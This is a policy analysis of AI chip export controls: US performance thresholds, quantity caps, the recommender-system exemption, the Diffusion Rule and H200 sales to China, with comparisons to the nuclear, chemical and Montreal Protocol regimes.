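Speed is the easiest property to check because manufacturers publish it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export rules, first set limits for AI chips in October 2022. A year later it dropped the speed at which chips exchange data as a criterion and adopted "performance density", which relates a chip's speed to its size. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes a "gray zone" of chips below the new limit that exporters had to report before selling. The 2023 rule also exempted chips for consumer applications, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to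 Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. With that exemption, BIS tried to infer a chip's use from the market it was made for, although a fast gaming chip can do much of the same arithmetic as a data-centre chip.

A speed limit separates fast chips from slow ones, but a government must still decide who may have the fast ones. In January 2026, BIS began to consider sales of the H200 and similar chips to China case by case, according to The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Washington had decided to accept more of the risk, though neither the H200's speed nor what a Chinese buyer could do with it had changed.

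The **quantity** of chips a buyer gets is a better guide to the danger than their speed. A US rule of January 2025 gave many countries an allocation of advanced chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that BIS would normally approve licences until a country's imports reached its allocation and refuse them afterwards. The rule also let a customer buy a limited amount each year without a licence, which the White House put at roughly 1,700 advanced chips. BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Under a national quota, a hospital that orders late can lose out to a less deserving customer that ordered early.

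Controls based on a buyer's **identity** depend on company records, which officials can usually obtain. Since November 2023 a seller has needed a US licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the company itself is elsewhere. BIS restated this rule in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A buyer can try to get around it by setting up a company with different owners on paper, so investigators have to trace who really controls that company. Even from honest ownership records, officials can learn little about how a company will use its chips if it does many things. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses AI chips both to choose videos for its users and to train large language models.

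**Declared purpose** is a direct test of how chips will be used, but it relies on the customer's word. In May 2025 BIS avoided this problem by treating one activity as a warning sign. If a data centre wanted chips to train AI models for a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country, the supplier had to consider whether the work might serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. This resembles the nuclear catch-all rule, but its trigger is broader because it also covers the many Chinese companies that train models for entirely commercial reasons.

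### The exemption for recommender systems

In November 2026 BIS went further and wrote a permitted purpose into its rules. The main part of the new regulation, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives companies from China and the other embargoed countries access to large amounts of compute. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of chip speed, summed across all the chips involved. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s are enough to exceed it.

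The rule therefore uses all four stand-ins. It covers chips based on their speed, limits their quantity by TPP, and identifies customers by where they are headquartered. It also accounts for purpose by exempting "commercial recommender systems", which BIS says do not pose the same threat to national security.

A recommender system uses what people have bought, watched or skipped to predict which products, videos or posts a user will like, and ranks them. To qualify for the exemption, a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting commercial products, services or content, according to the definition quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A system does not qualify if it can generate new text, images, audio, video or software, or if it contains a model that does. Anyone who relies on the exemption must report to BIS the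 customer's name, the amount of computing power and the checks carried out, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

The word "exclusively" helps an auditor because it rules out a cluster that recommends videos by day and trains a chatbot at night. But it is hard to apply to modern recommender systems. A video platform may use a language model to summarise each clip for the program that ranks them, and on a strict reading that could disqualify the whole system. Some recommenders also now resemble language models internally. In 2024 researchers at Meta described one with 1.5 trillion parameters that predicts a user's next action from the sequence of past ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. It would seem to meet the definition because it chooses among existing items, yet its chips perform very similar work to those running a language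 model.

That similarity makes it hard to check the declared purpose from outside the building. A service for the public is busiest when its users are awake, whereas a long training run draws nearly constant power day and night. But platforms also retrain their recommenders frequently on new data, so some of their legitimate work looks like any other training. Inspectors could use power and network records to detect a large discrepancy, such as a supposed video service with hardly any users, but not to detect a chatbot being trained on a fifth of the chips.

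Contracts can give the data centre more information about how customers use its chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends that operators obtain statements of what customers will use the chips for, including any model training, and reserve the right to audit them and suspend service. An auditor with access to the machines could examine the program files and job log, and confirm that the system returns only scores and item numbers. The audits would have to continue for as long as the customer uses the chips. Although National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the US rule treats a later change to a prohibited use as a new transfer that needs authorisation, even for chips already installed, someone still has to notice the change.

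Officials could also borrow the Convention's idea that quantities should fit the purpose. As an invented example, suppose an app has 100 million users who each open 100 new pages of suggestions a day. For each page, the system scores 1,000 items, using a billion operations per item. That is 10²² operations a day, which would take about 120 H100s running at full speed, or roughly 1,200 if they average a tenth of that speed. A customer who asked for 20,000 would have to explain why. A recommender ten times as large would need ten times as many chips, so the auditor has to see the actual model. Legal 500's account of the report to BIS mentions neither the number of users nor the size of the model. A club that adopted a similar exemption should ask for both.

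The exemption may not work as written. Katten notes that the rule's introduction seems to contradict it by giving operators that already serve recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence. BIS is accepting comments until January 2027 and may resolve this. The exemption also doesn't override the rule's other requirements. TikTok's planned data centre in the Brazilian state of Ceará might qualify by purpose, but the Brazilian magazine Veja's *Exceção dos EUA não garante chips para data center do TikTok* points out that chips going to Brazil generally need a licence anyway. Brazil is one of five countries that BIS singled out as having a high risk of diversion. BIS therefore trusts a declared purpose only where it is less worried about the destination.

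### When quantity can stand in for use

Supporters of chip controls have a good answer to much of this. Even if nobody knows what a single chip is doing, training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability reached so far, takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. The chips must constantly exchange results, so developers usually put them in one place or in a few places linked by very fast connections. Officials can therefore ignore small buyers and concentrate on a few large installations. Nuclear inspectors also reason partly by quantity. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb.

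The US limit shows how well this can work for training. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model on 758 H100s running continuously would take more than four and a half years, and the model would be badly out of date before it was finished. Splitting the chips between two buildings does not avoid the limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts sites together if they pool their computing resources and workloads, even if they are linked only digitally.

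Quantity is better for ruling out buyers with too few chips to train a frontier model than for identifying those who are training one. Large retailers, video platforms and cloud companies exceed the limit too, and BIS needed the recommender exemption because a limit based on quantity alone would have caught them.

Inference, or running a trained model, weakens even that conclusion. BIS wants to stop foreign adversaries from running advanced models as well as training them, and running one takes far fewer chips. At only a tenth of their full speed, 758 H100s could produce about 95,000 tokens a second with the same Llama model. That is enough for more than 4,000 copies of the model to write 20 tokens a second each, which is faster than most people read. Someone planning cyberattacks or mass disinformation could skip the training by downloading an open-weight model, whose trained parameters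 are available to anyone.

The copies don't need to be in one place either. If each parameter takes up one byte, the model fits in the memory of a single machine with eight H100s, and each machine can work without the others. A customer could rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres and, it seems, stay below the limit at every one. The club could lower the limit, but that would cover more universities and ordinary businesses. Training now presents some of the same difficulty, because developers increasingly improve models by having them attempt many tasks and learn from the results. These attempts are a form of inference, so developers can spread them across separate sites.

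A quantity limit on chips would not restrict small specialised models. In 2022 researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported an experiment with software that normally helps them find new medicines. The software penalised molecules that looked toxic, and the researchers changed it to reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours on the company's own server, it suggested 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and some new ones that it predicted would be more poisonous than VX. The researchers made none of them, and producing a usable weapon would take much more than a computer prediction. But no limit that leaves ordinary companies free to buy computers would have prevented the experiment. Anyone who tried to make one of the molecules would still need the right precursors, so the Australia Group's licences could be more useful than a chip club at that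 stage.

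## Weighing the cost to civilian buyers and sellers

Dangerous and harmless uses of AI chips overlap in the speed and number of chips they need, so any limit will block or delay some ordinary sales. Nuclear suppliers, chemical exporters and the Montreal Protocol's parties also accepted lost or delayed sales, but in far smaller markets.

### Four markets in 2025 dollars

Enrichment companies charge by the separative work unit (SWU), which measures the effort needed to separate uranium-235 from other uranium. A large power reactor needs more than 100,000 SWU a year. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026), American reactor owners bought 13 million SWU in 2025 at an average of $108.70 each. That comes to about $1.4 billion. World demand is around 50 million SWU, worth some $5.4 billion at the American price. Urenco, a European enricher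 with roughly a third of world capacity, had revenue of 2.09 billion euros in 2025 (World Nuclear News' *Urenco reports order book at record levels*). Scaling that up to total world capacity gives about $7 billion. The world market is probably worth between $5.4 billion and $7 billion.

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, is the best guide to the size of the CFC market. In the mid-1980s it sold about $600 million of CFCs a year, which was roughly 2 per cent of its revenue and about a quarter of the world market. The world market was therefore worth perhaps $2 billion to $2.5 billion in 1986, or $6 billion to $7 billion at 2025 prices.

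Nobody publishes total sales for the Australia Group's 89 precursors. A few bulk chemicals account for most of the value, including sodium cyanide, which mines use to extract gold from ore, and hydrogen fluoride, which is used to make refrigerants and to etch silicon in chip factories. Tonnages and bulk prices suggest that combined sales of the main ones are roughly $5 billion to $10 billion a year, though this could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

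The market for AI chips is much larger. Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026 and $115.8 billion for the quarter to October, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Data-centre sales, including networking equipment, made up $107.6 billion of the October figure, or about $8.3 billion a week, which is more than the world's uranium enrichers earn in a year.

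| Good | Annual sales, 2025 dollars | Share of the largest seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | $5–7 billion (2025) | Nearly all of Urenco's |
| CFCs | $6–7 billion (1986) | About 2 per cent of DuPont's |
| Main listed precursors | Perhaps $5–10 billion | Usually small |
| AI chips | About $430 billion (Nvidia's data-centre sales at the late-2026 rate; a few per cent less after inflation) | 93 per cent of Nvidia's |

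Nvidia's data-centre business is more than fifteen times the size of the other three markets combined, even on the high estimates for those markets. DuPont could also stop selling CFCs and sell the substitutes instead, but Nvidia has no comparable business to replace its lost sales.

Sales figures understate what buyers have at stake, however. American utilities spend $1.4 billion on enrichment that helps to generate nearly a fifth of the country's electricity. In the late 1980s American industry groups valued the equipment that relied on CFCs at about $135 billion, or some $390 billion in today's money. By that measure the Montreal Protocol's parties took on a very large market, which they could do because manufacturers found substitutes and owners could keep old refrigerators until they wore out. A company that cannot get AI chips has no substitute except slower chips or somebody else's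 data centre.

### What changes in a larger market

Turning away 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales would affect more than $4 billion of orders, while turning away the same share of the enrichment trade would lose sellers about $60 million a year. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the US rules of November 2026 on foreign data centres with Chinese customers could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, expected no effect on total revenue because customers were already waiting for more chips than the company could supply.

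Kress has an interest in reassuring investors, but her reasoning is sound. In a shortage, a seller that refuses one buyer can sell the chips to the next, so the refused buyer bears most of the loss. Once supply catches up, the seller loses the sale too. A club formed during a shortage will therefore seem to cost its own industry less than it eventually does.

Licensing work grows too, though by less than the value of the sales would suggest, because a few customers place very large orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) predicted only 100 extra applications a year in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for H200 sales to China. BIS put the added paperwork at 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes per application. That can hardly cover all the work, since an applicant must also arrange laboratory tests, describe the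 customer's security and list certain users who will have remote access to the chips. A club should plan its staffing around those checks.

Refusing a buyer also raises the price that buyer will pay someone else. Suppose a smuggler buys a machine with eight AI chips for $300,000 and can resell it in a restricted country for 50 per cent more. If officials seize one machine in ten, the average profit is 0.9 × $450,000 − $300,000, or $105,000 per machine. Leaving aside fines and prison, the trade stays profitable until officials seize a third of the machines. With the same mark-up and seizure rate, the average profit on a $300 cylinder of refrigerant would be $105.

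Even that was enough to attract smugglers. After rich countries stopped making most CFCs in the mid-1990s, traders smuggled them into the United States from countries that still produced them, and officials in Miami ranked them second only to cocaine as contraband. AI servers are worth dozens of times more per kilogram. The club therefore has to pay for enforcement as well as licensing, and stricter rules need more enforcement, as the diversion of chips to China has already shown.

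### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the United States tried to ration advanced chips worldwide with the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted destinations into three tiers. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names 18 allies and partners that could buy without restriction. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) counts 19, presumably because it includes the United States. It also counts 25 embargoed destinations that could buy almost nothing. The middle tier covered all other countries, including India, Brazil, Switzerland and Poland.

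Ordinary buyers in a middle-tier country could together import up to 50,000 advanced chips, which would cost $1.5 billion at about $30,000 each. Their government could double the cap by aligning its export controls, energy policy and technology security with those of the United States. A company that met strict security standards could obtain verified status and buy up to 320,000 chips over two years. Companies from the closest allies could get a broader version of this status and place up to 7 per cent of their worldwide AI computing capacity in any one country.

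The caps excluded orders below about 1,700 chips and chips for verified companies, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). In practice, the national cap applied to large buyers that could not, or would not, pass the security checks. These checks included FedRAMP High, the strictest US government standard for unclassified cloud services. A big American cloud company could meet that standard far more easily than a regional hosting firm in Poland, so the system pushed business towards the companies that were already largest.

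A flat cap also took no account of civilian demand. India and Iceland were both in the middle tier with the same basic allocation, or one chip for every 29,000 Indians and one for every eight Icelanders. The Montreal Protocol's drafters avoided this problem by measuring each industrial country's cuts against its own 1986 consumption. A club could set chip quotas similarly, by population, economic output or existing data-centre capacity, but it would still have to decide how to treat a country that starts with almost nothing and wants to catch up.

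The new administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. According to Mondaq, officials said it would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Among American technology firms, several attacked the rule in public and some AI companies supported it.

BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, so it is unknown whether the caps would have reduced smuggling or held back dangerous projects. The rule is better evidence of what one government can persuade others to accept. The US government consulted its partners but decided each one's tier alone, and allied governments placed in the middle tier had good reason to complain.

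The rules that replaced it leave most of the world freer to buy. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) says that exporters already needed licences for about 40 countries, to which BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Elsewhere, the main new restriction is the limit on remote access for companies from China and other embargoed countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this limit is less than half what the old rule let a buyer import without a licence. But the old figure applied to everything in a small order, while the new one applies only to computing power for those companies, so a hospital in Chile with no such customers is better off.

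Non-American companies in the five added countries are worse off. Their American competitors can receive chips there without a licence if the supplier reports the shipments to BIS every month. There is a security case for this exemption, since the US government can more easily inspect and punish companies based in the United States. A Malaysian data-centre owner may still see it as protection for American cloud companies, and a club with several supplier governments would struggle to agree on favouring one member's companies.

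### Selling the H200 for a 25 per cent payment

The US government rationed chips to countries it mostly wanted to supply. It normally refused sales to China until President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 there in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the government (JD Supra, 2026). An earlier arrangement for weaker chips had set the government's share at 15 per cent, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports to China Finally Approved*.

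TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, Nvidia brings it to the United States for testing, and the importer pays a 25 per cent tariff before the chip goes on to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the chip is sent through the United States and taxed as an import.

The licensing rule that followed in January 2026 covers chips below 21,000 units of total processing performance and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. BIS set several conditions for considering an application case by case:

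- The exporter must show that its sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received of the same product.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.
- An independent American laboratory must confirm the chip's specifications, though it may test a sample from each batch.

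Only the third condition deals with what happens to the chips after delivery. The first two protect American customers. The second ties China's limit for each chip to its sales in the United States, which are a poor guide to risk. If American companies have bought a million of one model, China may buy up to half a million, even if that many would be dangerous.

The rule also treats locations oddly. A Chinese company that applies for H200s to use in Shanghai can receive case-by-case review. If it wants the same chips for a data centre in Singapore, the Bureau of Industry and Security still presumes denial, even though inspectors would generally find the Singapore site easier to visit.

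In February 2026 Nvidia had licences to sell small amounts of H200 chips to China, but it had no revenue from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. The US government later approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them, Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports. Kress announced the halt on 17 November without explaining it. About 600,000 H200s were then held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China, while several large internet companies had each received around 10,000.

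These figures are hard to reconcile. The $2.4 billion covers Nvidia's whole Hopper family, which includes the H200. Even if all of it had come from H200s at $15,000 to $30,000 each, that would be only 80,000 to 160,000 chips. Most of the stock in Hong Kong must have been sold at another time or not yet booked as sales. It seems clear that far fewer chips reached Chinese data centres than Washington was prepared to allow, and that Beijing was the main obstacle.

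Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, defended the sales by saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The idea is that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips also write software for them, which keeps American products at the centre of the industry. Nvidia's Jensen Huang added that refusing to sell gives Chinese chipmakers a protected home market. Producers' lobbying also played a part, as Financial Express says the policy followed months of lobbying by Huang. It also helps Kessler's case that China would not get Nvidia's newest technology.

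Opponents answer that older chips can still train a powerful model if a buyer has enough of them. The US government's later limit on remote access, equal to about 750 H200s, supports their argument. One Chinese internet company's 10,000 H200s are 13 times that limit, and the stock in Hong Kong is 800 times the limit. BIS could reply that it had reviewed those sales and attached conditions to them. But if 750 chips in Malaysia need scrutiny because of what a Chinese company might do with them, the health of the American technology industry is not a good enough reason to allow hundreds of thousands in China.

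The payment is harder to defend than the sales. A tariff of 25 per cent on $2.4 billion would raise at most $600 million, which is trivial beside federal revenue, and it would not make the chips any safer. It also gives the government an income from the licences it approves. Neither the Nuclear Suppliers Group nor the Australia Group takes a share of its members' sales. If each government in a chip club collected such a fee, the members would have a reason to compete for the approvals they were supposed to coordinate.

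Nuclear suppliers have also weighed the revenue they would lose by refusing a buyer, though less openly. When they made an exception for India in 2008, American, French and Russian companies were hoping to sell it reactors. Russia has since expanded a plant it was already building there, but no American company has built a reactor in India, largely because Indian law could make suppliers liable for accidents. As with the H200, the supplying governments gave up the restriction immediately, but the sales then depended on decisions in the buyer's country.

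### Access to the market as an inducement

A large market can also help the club, because the more a country wants chips, the more it will promise to get them. Nuclear trade was a weaker inducement, since most countries had no reactors to supply. India did without most foreign nuclear trade for three decades rather than give up its weapons programme. Nearly every government now wants AI data centres, so the threat of being excluded from the chip trade ought to be more persuasive.

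The United States has tried to use this leverage. The Diffusion Rule offered governments a doubled cap if they aligned their policies with Washington's. American licences for chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates reportedly required a dollar of investment in US AI infrastructure for each dollar spent at home (Tom's Hardware, *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*). In early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a rule to extend such terms more widely. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have been approved quickly, medium-sized buyers would have had to accept American inspectors, and anyone installing 200,000 or more in one country would have needed assurances from its government and an investment in the United States. The department withdrew the draft within weeks.

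The argument is good when the buyer has no acceptable alternative and the condition concerns security. When a government agrees to let inspectors into its data centres, the club gains access it could not get by refusing to sell. But buyers will accept only so many conditions, and a demand for matching investment can double the price of a data centre without making it any safer. Such demands also give buyers more reason to look for another supplier.

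The argument fails for China, which refused most of the H200s to protect its own chipmakers. Market access is therefore likely to work best on middle-sized buyers that want to import chips and have little prospect of making them. Most of the world fits that description, and the club can offer the same access to governments it wants as members.

### Licensing widely and refusing rarely

Australia Group members license every export of a listed precursor but refuse few of them. This approach suits the AI chip market better than prohibition or fixed national quotas. It also creates a record of buyers, which a chip club needs even more than a chemical one does because a chip keeps working for years after the sale.

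The workload looks manageable if small orders are exempt. At $30,000 a chip, the Diffusion Rule's threshold of 1,700 chips is an order of about $51 million. Nvidia's annual data-centre sales of $430 billion would make up about 8,400 orders of that size, so even a worldwide licensing system could not receive many more applications than that. BIS alone handled nearly 40,000 applications a year for all kinds of goods in the early 2020s. The actual number should be lower than 8,400, because much of the trade is domestic and many orders are far larger than the threshold. The club would have to add up each buyer's purchases over a year, or customers would split their orders to stay below the threshold.

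Licensing can do harm even when governments refuse few applications. In July 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports to South Korea of three chip-making materials, including hydrogen fluoride, a precursor on the Australia Group's list. Japan cited security concerns, while South Korea saw retaliation for court rulings on wartime forced labour. Hydrogen fluoride exports fell to almost nothing that August, although Japan had not banned them, and Korean manufacturers rushed to find other sources. Members of a chip club should therefore agree on deadlines for decisions and give reasons for refusals, so that slow licensing does not act as an undeclared embargo.

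Australia Group members can also refuse so few sales because they broadly agree on which buyers are dangerous, and because those buyers account for a tiny part of the chemical trade. Neither condition holds for AI chip sales to China. A chip club could license sales to the rest of the world as the Australia Group does, but its members would need to decide separately how many chips to sell to China and give a security reason for that number. If they left the decision to ordinary licensing, each government would have to rule on a Chinese order worth billions of dollars, knowing that another member might accept it.

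## Setting a performance limit and keeping it current

A licensing system needs a list so that exporters know which chips it covers. The list defines AI chips by a few performance figures, which quickly become outdated. By the US government's measure, Nvidia's best chip of 2020 is less than a tenth as fast as its best chip of 2025. The older clubs also had to revise their lists, but never at that pace.

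### How the older clubs revised their lists

The Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed its first guidelines in September 1977 and then did not meet for more than 13 years. Strulak (1993), the Polish ambassador who chaired the group's 1992 meeting, recalls in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* that its list stayed the same throughout, although it clearly needed updating. Meanwhile the Zangger Committee, a separate body that interprets the export clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, kept meeting and added equipment for centrifuges, gaseous diffusion and reprocessing to its own list, which had started out nearly identical to the group's.

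The meetings stopped after France refused to make inspection of all a buyer's nuclear activities a condition of sale. Stewart found that the other governments chose to pause the meetings once they could not change France's mind, while Strulak puts more blame on suppliers' commercial interests. On either account, a dispute over the terms of sale also ended the technical work on the list.

Pakistan benefited from the lack of a meeting at which suppliers could raise new concerns. British officials knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be seeking inverters, which control the frequency of an electricity supply. Factories use them to run motors, and high-frequency models can run centrifuges. In 1978 Britain decided to control its own exports and then approached other governments individually, starting with the five it knew had manufacturers. Pakistan had working centrifuges by that year. When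 the Nuclear Suppliers Group finally took up dual-use goods in 1991, a working group drafted the rules and a list of some 65 items in only four meetings over nine months.

According to Brockmann, the Australia Group holds a plenary every year and usually one more meeting in between. Licensing officials agree most list changes without sending them to the plenary, and a permanent group of technical experts follows new developments. Between meetings, the group can adopt a change by a "silence procedure", under which a proposal passes if nobody objects before a deadline. Critics find the group slow, but Brockmann notes that it has agreed list changes more consistently than the other export control regimes.

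Under the Montreal Protocol, adding a substance takes an *amendment*, which binds only the countries that ratify it, but tightening the limits on a listed substance takes only an *adjustment*, which binds every party, including those that voted against it. The parties receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before they meet, and they try to reach consensus on it. If they can't, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after official notice.

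The parties used adjustments to turn the original halving of CFCs into a phase-out by 2000, and two years later they brought the date forward to 1996 for industrial countries. But they needed an amendment to cover hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs in many products and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. They adopted it in 2016, and it took effect in 2019, but only for countries that had ratified it.

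### Why slow revision was tolerable

A nuclear or chemical entry that was right when officials wrote it usually stayed right for decades, because the materials and equipment needed to make the weapons changed little. A bomb needed as much uranium-235 in 1991 as in 1978. Iraq's electromagnets followed a design from the Second World War. In the 1980s Iraq was buying thiodiglycol, the precursor German factories had used to make mustard gas in the First World War.

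The Nuclear Suppliers Group's long gap between revisions did harm because its list was incomplete from the start. Inverters were missing from 1978 to 1990, but the omission did not grow in that time. A limit on chip performance becomes outdated even if it was perfect on the first day, because manufacturers keep changing what they sell.

### How the US rules measure a chip

*Total processing performance* (TPP) is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation:

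TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

A multiplication and an addition count as two operations. If the chip can work with numbers of several lengths, the exporter uses the length that gives the highest score. Manufacturers often advertise a doubled speed that the chip reaches only when half the numbers are zeros, but BIS ignores it.

The A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. It performs 8-bit operations twice as fast, which gives the same score.

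*Performance density* is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern, three-dimensional transistors. Limiting it stops sellers from dividing a powerful chip into smaller ones to get under the TPP limit. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the main US limit of 4,800, and a buyer could connect four of them. But its density would still be 19.4, the same as the whole chip's.

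| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Silicon area (mm²) | Performance density | Link to other chips (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 |
| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 |

The H800 and H20 exist only because of the US limits. Nvidia made both for China.

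### The limits and the chips built to fit them

In October 2022 BIS required a licence for any chip that both scored at least 4,800 on its measure of arithmetic speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 only just met both conditions. Within about a month Nvidia was offering China the A800, an A100 with its link slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 followed in 2023. Nvidia did not reduce the arithmetic speed of either chip.

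A slower link makes it harder to train a model on many chips at once, but programmers can work around much of the problem. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

Nvidia had adapted to the first rule in a month, but BIS took nearly a year to respond, closing this gap in October 2023. By then Chinese companies had bought about 790,000 A800s and H800s, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Together those chips had the arithmetic capacity of between 250,000 and 790,000 H100s, depending on the mix of the two models.

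The 2023 rule dropped the link speed and required a licence for chips with either:

- a TPP of at least 4,800, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

A second band covered somewhat weaker data-centre chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400 for those with a density of at least 1.6 and 1,600 for those with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, so it fell just below the TPP threshold of the first rule and the density threshold of the second. Nvidia achieved the low density by keeping the H100's full-sized silicon and disabling much of its arithmetic hardware.

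Since the link speed no longer counted, Nvidia gave the H20 the full 900 gigabytes a second, along with faster memory than the original H100, at 4 terabytes a second against 3.35. To generate each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. So the H20 can be the better chip for running a large model, even though it has 15 per cent of the H100's TPP. BIS had limited what matters most for training but barely reduced the chip's usefulness for inference. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export licence, then agreed that summer to grant licences.

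BIS took longer to address memory. It added high-bandwidth memory to the control list in December 2024, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes. Its January 2026 rule, which opened the way for H200 sales to China, included a memory-speed limit for finished chips. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the rule's TPP limit of 21,000, so BIS seems to have set the limit to fit existing products.

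That rule also contains the best defence so far against chips designed to fall just under a limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted it to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, and exporters must explain any change to a model's specifications since launch. Nvidia therefore cannot design a new chip that scores 20,999 and expect the same treatment. But a closed list of models becomes obsolete as manufacturers stop making them.

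A performance limit is also hard to apply at the factory, because a contract manufacturer makes bare silicon and may not know what the finished chip will do. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million pieces of AI silicon from TSMC despite the export controls, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. US rules now treat certain advanced chips as exceeding the limit unless someone shows otherwise. In November 2026 BIS removed two ways for designers from China and several other countries to rebut this presumption, National Law Review (2026) reports.

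### A fixed limit or a moving one

The main TPP limit stayed at 4,800 through all these changes, while chips became faster. The B300, which Nvidia introduced in 2025, performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 54,000. The table compares the fixed limit with a hypothetical one set at 30 per cent of the TPP of the best chip on sale, because 4,800 was about 30 per cent of the H100's TPP.

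| Best chip on sale | TPP | Fixed limit of 4,800 as a share of it | Moving limit (30 per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 96 per cent | 1,498 |
| H100 (2022) | 15,832 | 30 per cent | 4,750 |
| B300 (2025) | 54,000 | 9 per cent | 16,200 |

Under the fixed limit, a restricted buyer would have needed roughly one permitted chip to match the best chip of 2020, three to match the best of 2022 and eleven to match the best of 2025. Under the moving limit, the buyer would always have needed a little over three. But the moving limit would have allowed everyone to buy the H100 in 2025, and an H100 can train the same models now as it could in 2022.

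(The B300's score depends on the 4-bit format, which suits inference better than training. With 16-bit numbers it would score roughly 36,000 to 40,000, and the H100 would stay restricted. A club that ties its limit to the best chip must also say which format counts.)

Whether the limit should be fixed or move as chips improve depends on what the club's members fear. If they want to stay ahead of a rival, a moving limit keeps the ratio between their best chips and those they export constant, and it spares ordinary trade. If they fear what anyone could do with a given amount of compute, such as training a model that helps to make weapons, a fixed limit fits better, because the release of faster chips doesn't reduce that danger.

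The United States has tried both a rising limit and a fixed one. In the 1990s and early 2000s it kept raising its limits on computer exports as ordinary machines reached them. For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, the limit rose from 7 billion theoretical operations a second in 1996 to 190 billion in 2002. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, rejected the old aim of staying only a couple of generations ahead and called for "as large of a lead as possible". The United States introduced the fixed limit of 4,800 three weeks later.

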